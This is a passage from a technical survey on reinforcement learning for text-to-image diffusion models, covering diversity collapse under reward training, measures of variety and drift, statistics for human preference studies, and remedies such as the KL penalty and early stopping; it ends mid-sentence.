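Liu and colleagues trained a model on PickScore without a KL penalty. All four scores they held out of training rose, but the model makes nearly identical pictures from different random seeds. Someone who asked it for four book covers to choose from would get almost the same cover four times.

The held-out scores could not reveal this, because each one rates a single picture with its prompt, and the reported figure is the average:

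$$\bar s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i, c)$$

Suppose four pictures of giraffes score 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, which average 0.85. Four copies of the last picture would average 1.1. The formula has no term that compares pictures with each other, so a generator always gets the highest average by making only its best-scoring picture.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how training gets there. Suppose the pictures for a prompt fall into several kinds, such as side views and close-ups, and kind $k$ has share $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$. In an idealised model of training, the shares change at the rate

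$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big)$$

A kind of picture becomes more common while its reward is above the overall average, and eventually only the kind with the highest reward remains. If side views score 0.80 and close-ups 0.79, the ratio of side views to close-ups grows as $e^{0.01t}$, slowly but without limit. The equation leaves out the KL penalty, which can stop this change before the close-ups vanish.

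### Higher scores with half the variety

Passaro and colleagues tracked a held-out score and variety in the same training runs. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with a weak KL penalty, using RAM, one of the newer methods that weight whole pictures by their score. ImageReward played no part in the training. They measured variety as DreamSim diversity, the average perceptual distance between pictures made from the same prompt. These are averages over three runs:

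| Training step | ImageReward, GenEval prompts | Diversity, GenEval prompts | ImageReward, DrawBench | Diversity, DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.84 | 0.302 | 0.86 | 0.274 |
| 30 | 1.12 | 0.179 | 1.03 | 0.186 |
| 120 onwards | 1.19 to 1.23 | 0.155 to 0.168 | 0.98 to 1.09 | 0.174 to 0.201 |

On the GenEval prompts, variety fell by about 40% in the first 30 steps, while ImageReward rose steeply. The runs took 157 steps on average to reach a GenEval score of 0.95, so most of the loss came in the first fifth of that time, and a first check halfway through would have been too late to prevent it.

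Models trained with other methods show the same pattern. The table compares them at GenEval scores between 0.94 and 0.96. Each cell gives the value for GenEval prompts first, then the value for DrawBench.

| Model | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.302 / 0.274 |
| Flow-GRPO | 1.22 / 1.01 | 0.155 / 0.189 |
| AWM | 1.03 / 0.57 | 0.095 / 0.132 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1.23 / 1.09 | 0.109 / 0.143 |
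| DiffusionNFT, with preference models added to the reward | 1.48 / 1.46 | 0.102 / 0.106 |

Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT have almost the same ImageReward on GenEval prompts, but DiffusionNFT's pictures are much more alike. Adding preference models to the reward raised ImageReward further and restored no variety. (ImageReward is not a fair held-out score for that last model, because closely related models supplied part of its reward.)

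The Flow-GRPO model appears to be the public version trained with a KL penalty. Its ImageReward on DrawBench is 1.01, and Liu and colleagues report 1.03 for that version and 0.44 without the penalty. They found that the penalty prevented the collapse when training against PickScore, but variety still fell by half when training against GenEval.

Because of these results, Passaro and colleagues publish held-out rewards but measure reward hacking by drift from the base model and by diversity. Liu and colleagues rely on held-out scores, as does GRPO-Guard.

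Passaro and colleagues are right that such scores don't measure variety, but dropping them would hide other damage. For example, DeQA detected the loss of technical quality when Flow-GRPO was trained on GenEval without a penalty. A diversity score doesn't separate good pictures from bad ones, and it can rise if each picture contains different artifacts. In the table above, ImageReward on DrawBench did flag AWM, the model with the least variety on GenEval prompts. When Passaro and colleagues trained on text with the weakest penalty in their results table, ImageReward on the text prompts fell from 1.00 to 0.55.

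A rise in ImageReward can reflect a real improvement, since GenEval training makes pictures match their prompts better. But the set of pictures can become less useful even as the individual pictures improve, so a training run needs measurements of both.

### Four ways to compare sets of pictures

DreamSim is a neural network whose developers trained it to agree with people about how similar two images look. It turns picture $x_i$ into a list of numbers, which the program scales to length 1 and calls $z_i$. The diversity of $n$ pictures from one prompt is their mean pairwise distance:

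$$\text{Div} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1 - z_i \cdot z_j\big)$$

Identical pictures give 0. The measure uses only the trained model's pictures, so it detects lost variety but not drift.

The Fréchet distance measures drift. An encoder, such as Inception-v3 or DINOv2, describes each picture by a list of features. The program then computes the mean $\mu$ of each feature and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. For the trained model $p$ and the base model $q$,

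$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_p - \mu_q \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\Big(\Sigma_p + \Sigma_q - 2\big(\Sigma_q^{1/2}\Sigma_p\Sigma_q^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares distances between the two models' pictures with distances inside each set. In the form that Passaro and colleagues use, with $x, x'$ from the trained model and $y, y'$ from the base model,

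$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert^b - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert^b - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert y-y'\rVert^b, \qquad 0<b<2$$

The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two models give to each finished picture. Nobody can compute those exactly, but the KL divergence along the sampling path, which adds up the penalty from GRPO over the denoising steps, gives an upper limit:

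$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) \;\le\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[k_t\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t) - v_{\text{base}}(x_t)\rVert^2\big]$$

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose brightness is the only feature, and the base model gives 1/8 of its pictures a brightness of 2, 3/4 a brightness of 4 and 1/8 a brightness of 6. The table compares three trained models with this base model. MMD is calculated with $b=1$, and the KL divergence is the exact value for the finished pictures.

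| Model | Mean pairwise distance | Fréchet distance | MMD² | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every picture at 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Every picture brighter by 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.59 | infinite |
| Half at 3, half at 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.31 | infinite |

Mean pairwise distance detects the complete collapse in the second row but not the brighter pictures. It is also higher for the model in the last row than for the base model, although that model makes only two kinds of picture. The same could happen with DreamSim. If a set of 64 pictures contained 32 copies each of two images 0.6 apart, its diversity would be 0.305, slightly above the base model's real value on GenEval prompts. The repetition would show up in each picture's distance to its nearest neighbour, which would be 0.

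The Fréchet distance gives the same value for the collapse and for the brighter pictures, so it can't distinguish them. It doesn't detect the last model's change, because that model's mean and standard deviation match the base model's. MMD detects all three changes but gives the collapse the smallest value.

KL divergence also grows slowly as a model loses variety. If a model keeps only a fraction $f$ of the base model's output, in the original proportions, the divergence is $-\ln f$. This is 0.69 when the model loses half of the output, and 4.2 when it loses all but one part in 64.

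### What each measure needs

Mean pairwise distance works with few pictures. Zhang and Liu used eight pictures for each of 200 prompts, which gives 28 pairs per prompt. They measured distance with DINOv2 features instead of DreamSim. Passaro and colleagues used 64 pictures for each of 256 prompts, or 16,384 for each model and prompt set.

The Fréchet distance needs far more pictures per prompt. It commonly uses 2,048 Inception-v3 features, but 64 pictures can show variation in at most 63 directions, so the covariance estimate is poor. Passaro and colleagues warn that their values are much larger than usual and are meaningful only relative to each other. On GenEval prompts, they report 114 for Flow-GRPO, 144 for DiffusionNFT and 159 for AWM. A tester can estimate how much of such a value is sampling noise by computing the distance between two sets of base-model pictures generated from different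 seeds.

They also compute the distance separately for each prompt before averaging. If they pooled the images from all prompts, the set could look varied even if the model produced the same picture every time it was given the same prompt, because pictures of zebras would still differ from pictures of toasters.

MMD doesn't need an encoder. Passaro and colleagues compute it on the generator's own compressed representation of images, with eight base-model images per prompt, though they use it as an extra reward and not as a test. Without an encoder, the distances probably correspond less well to the differences people notice. For example, moving a giraffe sideways might change the distance as much as replacing it with a zebra.

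Measuring the KL divergence along the sampling path requires no encoder and no set of finished pictures from each model. It requires running the trained and base models on the same half-finished pictures, which training already does when it includes the KL penalty. However, the total can be large even if the distribution of finished pictures hasn't changed, because it includes changes in the intermediate steps. It also depends on how much noise the sampler adds, so values from runs with different noise settings aren't comparable.

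The denoising steps that matter most for variety get the least weight in that total. *DiverseGRPO* generated pictures that shared their early denoising steps and then split. The more steps the pictures shared, the more alike they were, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. $k_t$ is smallest at these noisy early steps, so a model can lose much of its variety in layout with a modest increase in the measured divergence.

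### Preference mode collapse

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "preference mode collapse" for training that drives a generator towards a narrow set of high-scoring pictures, such as ones with the same face, the same glossy style or the same overexposure. To measure it, they built DivGenBench, a benchmark of 3,200 prompts with 800 for each of four properties:

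- For identity, the prompts request portraits of people of different ages, ethnicities and features. A face-recognition network computes the average similarity between all the faces, so a lower score is better.
- For style, the prompts name 27 art styles. The program finds the real painting closest to each picture and estimates how much of a large collection the generator's pictures would match, relative to a set of real paintings.
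- For layout, the prompts request two to five objects. A detector draws boxes around them, and the score is 1 minus the average overlap between boxes in different pictures from the same prompt.
- For tone, the prompts specify brightness, contrast or saturation. The score is the sum of the standard deviations of those three quantities over all the pictures.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1, a version of the HPS preference model, for 300 steps with each of two methods:

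| Score | Base model | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (training reward) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Style | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.703 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.417 | 6.068 | 5.888 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |

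With Flow-GRPO, the style score fell by three quarters and the tone score by more than half, while ImageReward rose slightly. The aesthetic score and GenEval also fell, so ordinary held-out scores gave some warning in these runs.

Human raters noticed the loss too. Twenty raters compared pictures from five models and chose the model that best reflected the requested variety. For tone, they chose the base model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%, where random choice would give each model 20%. The fifth model, the researchers' own remedy, came first, and they also designed the benchmark. But their stake in the result doesn't readily explain why both older methods did worse than the base model.

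The benchmark combines two failures, ignoring the prompt's requests and producing too little variety within a prompt. Only the layout score compares pictures from the same prompt. The other three scores compare pictures from different prompts, so they fall when a generator ignores what the prompt requests. A model that brightens every picture will fail a prompt for dim light even if its pictures vary in every other way. A model could also follow every style request and still produce the same picture for every seed. A tester also needs to measure DreamSim diversity within each prompt to distinguish the two failures.

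### When less variety is acceptable

Some variety consists of mistakes. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and the base model draws three, four or five, training should remove the pictures with three and five. Drift is unavoidable when a model learns a skill. The base model rarely puts objects in the requested position, so a model that reliably places them correctly has to make different pictures.

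Zhang and Liu found that the average distance between pictures from the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after GenEval training with the KL penalty. They attribute part of the fall to the model making fewer mistakes, because incorrect pictures are varied and the measure includes them. The fall was largest for prompts about position, from 0.39 to 0.22, where the trained model repeats one layout. Correct pictures don't need to share a layout, since a cup can stand left of an umbrella in many different scenes. A tester can separate the effect of fewer mistakes from that of repeated layouts by measuring the distance among correct pictures only, before and after training.

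A prompt can also fix most of the scene. "A red stop sign, seen from the front, on a plain white background" leaves little to vary, so similar pictures are correct, while "A photo of four giraffes" leaves the landscape, weather, viewpoint and grouping open. Some users also want consistency, for example in a catalogue where every product needs the same lighting.

A trained model can also legitimately produce more varied pictures than its base model. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) presents a method that increases the variety of pictures from existing flow-matching models without retraining them. On Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5, the method raised diversity with only a marginal change in how well pictures matched their prompts. With FLUX.1-dev, sample pictures for prompts that specified a number of objects became more varied in composition and still showed the right number. A trained model that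 matches the base model's diversity may therefore still offer users less choice than it could.

### Choosing prompts, seeds and encoders

Both models should generate the same number of pictures, using the same seeds, number of steps, resolution and guidance scale. Guidance controls how strongly the prompt steers generation, and a higher setting usually reduces variety. Passaro and colleagues used the same 64 seeds for every model. They also compared saved versions with equal rewards, because a run that has trained for longer is likely to have lost more variety.

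A trained model's diversity score needs to be reported with the base model's score. *DiverseGRPO* reports a DreamSim diversity of 0.128 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO training on PickScore without a penalty, and 0.163 after training on HPSv3. The results table has no figure for the base model, so readers can't tell how much variety either run lost. Passaro and colleagues measured the same base model at 0.302 on GenEval prompts, 0.274 on DrawBench and 0.258 on prompts for text. Because the score varies with the prompts and *DiverseGRPO* used different ones, the 0.302 can't serve as the missing baseline.

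The choice of prompts can decide whether a collapse is visible at all. This is what Passaro and colleagues found after training on text with RAM, for two of the encoders that DreamSim can use:

| Prompts and encoder | Base model | Weak KL penalty | Strong KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts, OpenCLIP | 0.258 | 0.128 | 0.192 |
| Text prompts, DINO | 0.307 | 0.248 | 0.292 |
| DrawBench, OpenCLIP | 0.274 | 0.245 | 0.252 |
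| DrawBench, DINO | 0.372 | 0.347 | 0.358 |

With the weak penalty and the OpenCLIP encoder, diversity fell by half on the text prompts but by only 11% on DrawBench, so testing only on general prompts would have missed most of the drop.

The measured loss of variety also depends on the encoder. On the text prompts, the score fell by 19% with DINO and by 50% with OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP, like CLIP, probably responds strongly to words in a picture. Once every picture shows the requested text correctly, their OpenCLIP embeddings may be more alike for that reason alone, and part of the 50% drop would then be a legitimate effect of better spelling. Looking at the pictures, or covering the lettering before measuring, would help to check this.

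An encoder used in training shouldn't also be used to measure diversity or drift, because the model could learn to make images that differ in that encoder's features but look the same to people. When Passaro and colleagues added a diversity or drift term to the reward, they excluded comparisons that used the same encoder or a closely related one.

For a routine check, 200 prompts with eight seeds each are a reasonable start. Half the prompts should resemble the training prompts and half should not, and all of them should leave some details open, such as the setting or the viewpoint. A few extra prompts that specify nearly every detail can serve as a control, since low diversity is no cause for concern there. The tester should report one result for all pictures and another for correct pictures only. The second result should leave out prompts for which either model has fewer than two correct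 pictures. The first check should come early, after a few dozen steps with a fast method such as RAM.

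## Comparing models with human raters

Measures of variety and drift show how much training has changed a generator, but not whether people like the change. The direct way to find out is to show people a picture from the trained model and one from its base model side by side and ask which is better.

### Setting up the comparison

Each model generates one image per prompt with the same settings, and nobody selects the images by hand. Raters don't know which model made which image. A program randomly assigns the images to the left and right, so a rater's habit of choosing one side doesn't favour either model.

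In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on selected images without using a reward, but their evaluation design also suits reinforcement learning. They compared each tuned model with the original on 500 prompts, and used 128 other prompts to choose training settings and decide when to stop. Three experts judged each pair separately on match with the prompt, aesthetic quality, complexity, and freedom from defects. The experts could call a tie, and the majority decided.

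When human raters answered separate questions about each quality, the tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large won 62% of comparisons on aesthetics and 72% on complexity, but only 41% on freedom from defects. Its ImageReward score did not reflect the extra defects, rising from 1.01 to 1.12.

Three questions cover most of what matters for a model trained on a reward: which picture matches the prompt better, which has better technical quality, and which the rater would choose overall. The third is necessary because the first two don't show whether people would accept a slightly damaged picture that shows the right objects. The team should choose one main question before collecting answers, because if the models are equal, three independent questions tested at the 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive.

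The wording of a rating form also affects how well raters agree. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, tried two versions of a form on 200 images. Raters judged general quality on the first, and on the second they judged whether the image looked real or AI-generated, with a precise label for every answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for quality and from 0.07 to 0.26 for match with the prompt when raters used the second form.

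Otani and colleagues prefer rating each image alone, partly because an image can win a comparison just by being paired with a poor one. That matters less here, because the trained model is compared with the base model, which is the one it needs to beat.

A tie rule needs to cover every combination of votes. With three raters and a tie option, one rater may choose the first picture, one the second and one neither, which can reasonably be called a tie. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) had 18 people compare a tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the original on 60 prompts, and counted a prompt as a tie only if the votes split evenly. Under that rule, a prompt that goes 10 to 8 counts as much as one that goes 18 to 0. The large panel doesn't make up for the small number of prompts. If no prompts were tied, a model would have to win at least 39 of the 60, or 65%, for the result to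 be clear.

### How many pairs a comparison needs

If people had no preference between two models, each would win a pair with probability one half. The two-sided binomial test gives the chance of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. For 60 wins in 100 pairs, it is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.5^{100} \approx 0.057$$

so a 60–40 result is not quite clear at the usual 5% level, and 61–39 is. The 95% interval for the true win rate runs from about 50% to 70%, which allows anything from no preference to a strong one.

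A result of exactly 55–45 becomes significant at a little over 400 pairs. But a team that plans for 400 pairs has only about an even chance of success when the true win rate is 55%, because the observed rate will fall below 55% about half the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result when the true win rate is $p$, the number of pairs should be about

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

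| True win rate | Pairs needed for an 80% chance | Chance of a clear result with 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 13% |
| 60% | 195 | 46% |
| 65% | 85 | 83% |
| 70% | 47 | 98% |

Ties change the calculation because the usual test drops them and compares only wins with losses. If a model has 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 ties, counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 60%, the same as 60 wins and 40 losses. But the test on the 70 decided pairs gives a $p$ of about 0.02, compared with 0.057 for 60 wins and 40 losses without ties. A published win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of ties.

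The same arithmetic applies to the real labels in Bhatnagar's comparison of the GenEval-trained model with picked base-model images. People judged each image correct or incorrect. The same person judged both images for a prompt, so a strict labeller lowered both models' results alike. The verdicts on the two images differed for only 96 of the 398 prompts. The trained model was right on 59 of these and the picked base image on 37, which gives the gap of 5.5 points and a $p$ of 0.03. An earlier check on 80 prompts had found a gap of 1.3 points, with an interval from 8.8 points in favour of the trained model to 6.3 in favour of the base images. That result alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the two were equal.

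Several raters per pair add less information than the same number of raters on different pairs, because their answers depend on the same two pictures. If $m$ people judge each of $n$ pairs and their answers have correlation $\rho$, the judgements are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreNet*, had three people judge pairs from 72 prompts, which gives 216 judgements for each pair of models. The raters agreed with each other 64.4% of the time. With two choices and evenly matched models, that is a correlation of about 0.29, so the 216 judgements are worth about 137. For the same number of judgements, 216 prompts with one rater each would give a more precise average, though nobody could then measure how well the raters agree.

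### GRPO-Guard's 100 pairs

Wang and colleagues compared GRPO-Guard with the uncorrected training methods on 100 pairs of images each for the GenEval and text tasks. People judged image quality, prompt match and overall quality, and could call a tie. The researchers report a clear advantage for GRPO-Guard in image quality and overall quality, but don't claim one for prompt match. Training reached almost the same reward with and without the correction, so this is what one would expect if the correction mainly limits damage. However, 100 pairs per task would probably be too few to detect a modest difference in prompt match. The comparison also left out the base model, so it can't rule out that GRPO-Guard made the images worse too, but by less than the uncorrected methods did.

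Whether human raters prefer a model's pictures can depend on which model it is compared with. Mao and colleagues compared their method, Adv-GRPO, with Flow-GRPO and with the base model, Stable Diffusion 3. When both methods were trained on text, people preferred Adv-GRPO's pictures to Flow-GRPO's for aesthetics 85.3% of the time. Against the base model, Adv-GRPO won 77.6% of comparisons on how well the pictures matched the prompt but was slightly behind on aesthetics.

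The number of judgements behind these percentages is uncertain. The paper's main text describes 12 experts, 100 prompts for each comparison and 12,000 judgements in total, while the appendix describes 100 questions with three answers each, or 300 in total. The percentages fit the larger number better. Adv-GRPO trained with PickScore beat the base model on aesthetics 72.6% of the time, and 300 answers can't produce that figure, since 217 wins would be 72.3% and 218 would be 72.7%.

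Leaving out the base model can also make a weak result look strong. In *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025), people chose the best of three images, one from DanceGRPO and two from variants of the paper's method. The two variants together won 72.5% of the choices, which the paper describes as a significant superiority, but random choice would have given them 66.7%.

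### Trained models against their own base models

*ExploreNet* includes the comparison that GRPO-Guard lacks. Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval 2 with Flow-GRPO and with their own method. Their method learns how much random noise to add to each part of the half-finished image during training. Human raters saw prompts from six sources, including DPG-Bench and a set of text prompts, so the study tested general usefulness more than the trained skill.

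Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval 2 score from 0.24 to 0.50. In the human comparison with the base model, it had 118 wins, 90 losses and 8 ties, a win rate of 56.5% with ties counted as half. The interval of 48.6% to 64.4% includes 50%, so raters showed no clear preference despite the higher score. Many of the prompts may not have required the skills that improved, and the sample was too small to confirm a difference of this size.

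ExploreNet did better with the same reward. Its published win rate of 67.2% is an average of its results against Flow-GRPO and the base model, and the figures for the three models imply that it beat the base model about 68% of the time. Training on a question-based score can therefore produce pictures that people prefer on varied prompts. Flow-GRPO's published win rate is only 45.0% because half of its comparisons were against ExploreNet. That figure doesn't mean that Flow-GRPO lost to the base model.

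The evidence for text rewards is less favourable. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, had 10 people choose the best of four shuffled images without knowing which model made them. The base model was Qwen-Image-2512, which already renders text well. On text accuracy, people chose the base model 21.3% of the time and the version trained with Flow-GRPO on an OCR reward 9.4% of the time, so the training seems to have made the text look less accurate to people.

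A four-way choice, however, is harder to interpret than a paired one. If the OCR-trained model came second every time, it would get no votes, despite beating two of its three rivals. If the two models kept the same relative shares without the others, the OCR-trained version would win about 31% of direct comparisons with its base. That assumption often fails when some options resemble each other, and a paired test would not need it. Hu and colleagues also designed one of the competing methods, although this doesn't obviously explain why the base model did better than the OCR-trained one.

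Mao and colleagues found better prompt match after OCR training, but Hu and colleagues found worse text accuracy. The difference may come from the base models. Stable Diffusion 3 had a text accuracy of 0.58 before training, so it had many obvious misspellings to correct. A generator that already spells most words correctly has less to gain, and more of the errors people notice in its images are malformed letters that the recogniser accepts.

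### Human rankings beside benchmark rankings

Public leaderboards turn many paired votes into a rating for each model. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of $\Delta$ points predicts a win rate of

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

Ban and colleagues' gain of 69 points on Arena would then mean that users choose the trained FLUX.2-dev over its base about 60% of the time. This preference is real but moderate. Because the reward combined different scores, the gain is weak evidence of what training on GenEval or text-recognition scores alone would do.

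Voters on such leaderboards can reward attractive lighting, which GenEval and DPG-Bench don't measure, so a model could rank high with voters and low on both benchmarks. Rankings by people who judged correctness are a fairer test of what these benchmarks are meant to measure, but they can't show how well either one predicts public votes.

In the human audit of GenEval, the rank correlation between the benchmark's and people's rankings of the eight generators is 0.90. Most of that correlation comes from easy distinctions, such as Stable Diffusion 2.1 being worse than Qwen-Image. Among the five generators that people ranked highest, it is only 0.60. A trained model and its base can be closer to each other than these generators are, so the 0.90 correlation is little evidence that GenEval would rank such a pair correctly.

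A score that otherwise ranks models reasonably can also overrate a model trained against it. Otani and colleagues tested LAFITE, an older generator whose training used CLIP, alongside three other generators and real photographs. LAFITE had the highest CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its caption, at 0.82 against 0.76 for the photographs. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated LAFITE's match with the caption at 3.73, against 4.78 for the photographs. They rated its realism at 1.77 on the same scale, the lowest of all.

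### The number of labels for a stable ranking

Wang and colleagues used the 1,200 human-labelled cases from *UniGenBench++*, each judged by five people, to measure how many cases are needed for a stable ranking of ten generators. For each subset size, they drew 500 random subsets, balanced across the generators, and compared each subset's ranking with the ranking from the full set.

| Labelled cases | Individual judgements | Average rank correlation | Range of 95% of subsets |
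|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.59 | 0.13 to 0.91 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 0.83 | 0.62 to 0.97 |
| 600 | 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| 800 | 4,000 | 0.93 | 0.81 to 0.99 |

A subset of 100 cases has only ten per generator, so a single verdict changes a generator's score by ten points. Wang and colleagues recommend 600 to 800 cases, which gives 60 to 80 per generator.

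Even that figure is probably too low for close contests. Every subset comes from the same 1,200 cases, so the correlation must reach 1 at full size, however uncertain the full ranking is. GPT-4o-1.5 came first with 94.2% and Nano Banana Pro second with 92.5%, a difference of two cases out of 120. The labels also record whether an image met one stated requirement, which people agree on far more often than preferences. Agreement between pairs of annotators was 91% here, compared with 64.4% for preferences in *ExploreNet*. A ranking by preference would therefore probably need more judgements.

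The table of win rates is a better guide to the size of a study that compares one trained model with its base, since such a study doesn't need to rank ten models. About 200 prompts with three raters each would probably detect a true 60–40 preference. Detecting a 55–45 preference would take several hundred more prompts.

### What people miss

People make mistakes too, especially when they work quickly. Otani and colleagues compared groups of paid online workers who had been screened in different ways. Workers who had met only age and experience requirements took a median of 12 seconds per task, and their alpha for realism was 0.11. Workers with the platform's "Master" qualification took 25 seconds and reached 0.53. The Masters rated generated images 1.93 points less realistic than real photographs on the five-point scale. The faster group found a gap only half as large, 0.97 points, apparently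 because they worked less carefully.

Careless answers reduce a measured preference in the same way. If half the raters choose at random, a true win rate of 60% becomes 55%, and the study needs about four times as many pairs to detect it. A few pairs with an obvious answer, such as a clean image beside a badly corrupted copy, help identify these raters.

Raters making a quick overall choice can easily read "COFFEF" as "COFFEE" or miss a fifth giraffe behind the others. It is safer to have them type the text they see and count the objects before they state a preference. Even careful labellers need written rules for unclear cases. In Bhatnagar's study, a second person checked the prompts that only one model had solved, and the two labellers disagreed on 5 of 55, each time over how to read a colour or a count. After they agreed on rules, the number of prompts solved only by the base model rose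 from three to five, while the number solved only by the trained model stayed at 20.

Some disagreement between raters reflects taste rather than error. One rater may want a plain product photograph and another a dramatic one, and an average win rate of 50% can hide two groups with opposite preferences. Reporting results for each rater and type of prompt would reveal this. The overall result also depends on how many prompts of each type the test contains. In Bhatnagar's first check, the trained model led by 37 points on prompts about position, but the picked base images led by 2 points on the rest.

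Human raters may also prefer strong colours. Some of the oversaturation in generators trained on preference models could come from the human votes used to train those preference models. Alternatively, the preference models could have exaggerated a weak human preference or acquired the bias in some other way. A team can test its own raters by including pairs that show the same base-model image twice, once with its saturation raised by 20%. If the raters usually choose the more saturated copy, a win for an oversaturated model is weak evidence that its pictures are better. The team can then check whether the trained model still wins among pairs with similar saturation.

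## Reducing over-optimisation and what each remedy costs

When human evaluations or held-out scores show that training has damaged a generator, its developers can keep it closer to the base model, correct the reward, or change how training turns rewards into updates. Most of these remedies require extra time, models or labelled images, and some protect against one kind of scoring error while making another worse.

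### The KL penalty and early stopping

Early stopping is the remedy that adds the least overhead. The developer saves checkpoints during training and keeps one from before image quality declined. The KL penalty applies throughout training and penalises the generator for diverging from the base model. If the two remedies had the same effect, a model trained with the penalty would match some earlier checkpoint from the run without it in both reward and image quality.

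Liu and colleagues conclude from their learning curves that the two are not equivalent. The run with the penalty nearly matched the reward of the run without it and kept its image quality. To get this result, they adjusted the penalty's weight $\beta$ until the distance from the base model stayed small and nearly constant.

Liu and colleagues compare final models, which probably exaggerates the difference. Their run without a penalty may have reached its GenEval score of 0.95 well before it ended. He and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 0.95 without a penalty, in 2,000 steps. Their model lost 0.10 on ImageReward and 0.48 on PickScore, while Liu and colleagues' model without the penalty lost 0.43 and 1.18. The two groups used different settings, but the figures suggest that stopping sooner avoids much of the damage, though not all of it. Liu and colleagues' model trained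 with the penalty ended 0.16 above the base model on ImageReward and level with it on PickScore.

Early stopping is even less effective at preserving variety. When Passaro and colleagues trained on GenEval, most of the drop in variety came in the first fifth of the run, long before the reward reached its target.

The main cost of the penalty is time. He and colleagues compared runs of equal length with a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) and with none. The GenEval score after 2,000 steps was 0.81 with the penalty and 0.94 without it, and text accuracy after 600 steps was 0.86 and 0.92. They also trained models to draw one to nine objects and tested them on ten and eleven, again after 2,000 steps:

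| KL penalty | One to nine objects | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| $\beta = 0.04$ | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| None | 77% | 28% | 15% |

The base model almost never draws ten objects correctly, so a penalty for leaving it also slows the learning of a real skill. (Automated counts of so many objects are unreliable, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

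A penalty can also delay over-optimisation without preventing it. He and colleagues trained the same base model with DiffusionNFT and $\beta = 0.04$. Between steps 400 and 1,200, the GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90, but ImageReward fell from 1.14 to 0.89 and the aesthetic score fell from 4.87 to 4.55, compared with 5.07 for the base model. Liu and colleagues also report that occasional hacking remained on certain prompts. A run with a penalty therefore still needs held-out scores and a stopping rule.

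### Cleaner training images without a penalty

Some developers drop the penalty because it slows training. Wang and Yu (2025) did so for most of their experiments in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*. They kept it for GenEval, because without it performance degraded badly or the model collapsed, and after careful tuning they set its weight, $\beta$, to 0.001. This is a fortieth of Flow-GRPO's value, but the two may not be comparable because they also changed how the program computes each step's probability.

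In their GenEval results, the penalty raised the trained score from 0.95 to 0.97 for Flow-GRPO and from 0.94 to 0.97 for their own method. A penalty can therefore stabilise training as well as protect image quality. Their tables give only the trained score for the other rewards, so readers can't tell what quality or variety those models lost.

Their method, Flow-CPS, corrects a different source of error. Flow-GRPO removes too little old noise to make room for the fresh noise it adds. A step from $t$ to $t-\Delta t$ should leave noise of strength $t-\Delta t$. The actual strength is

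$$\sqrt{(t-\Delta t)^2 + \frac{(\sigma_t\Delta t)^2}{t} + \Big(\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)^2}$$

With Flow-GRPO's usual noise setting, a step from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves noise of about 0.415. The excess builds up over the steps, so the scorer rates visibly noisy images. Flow-CPS divides the noise differently:

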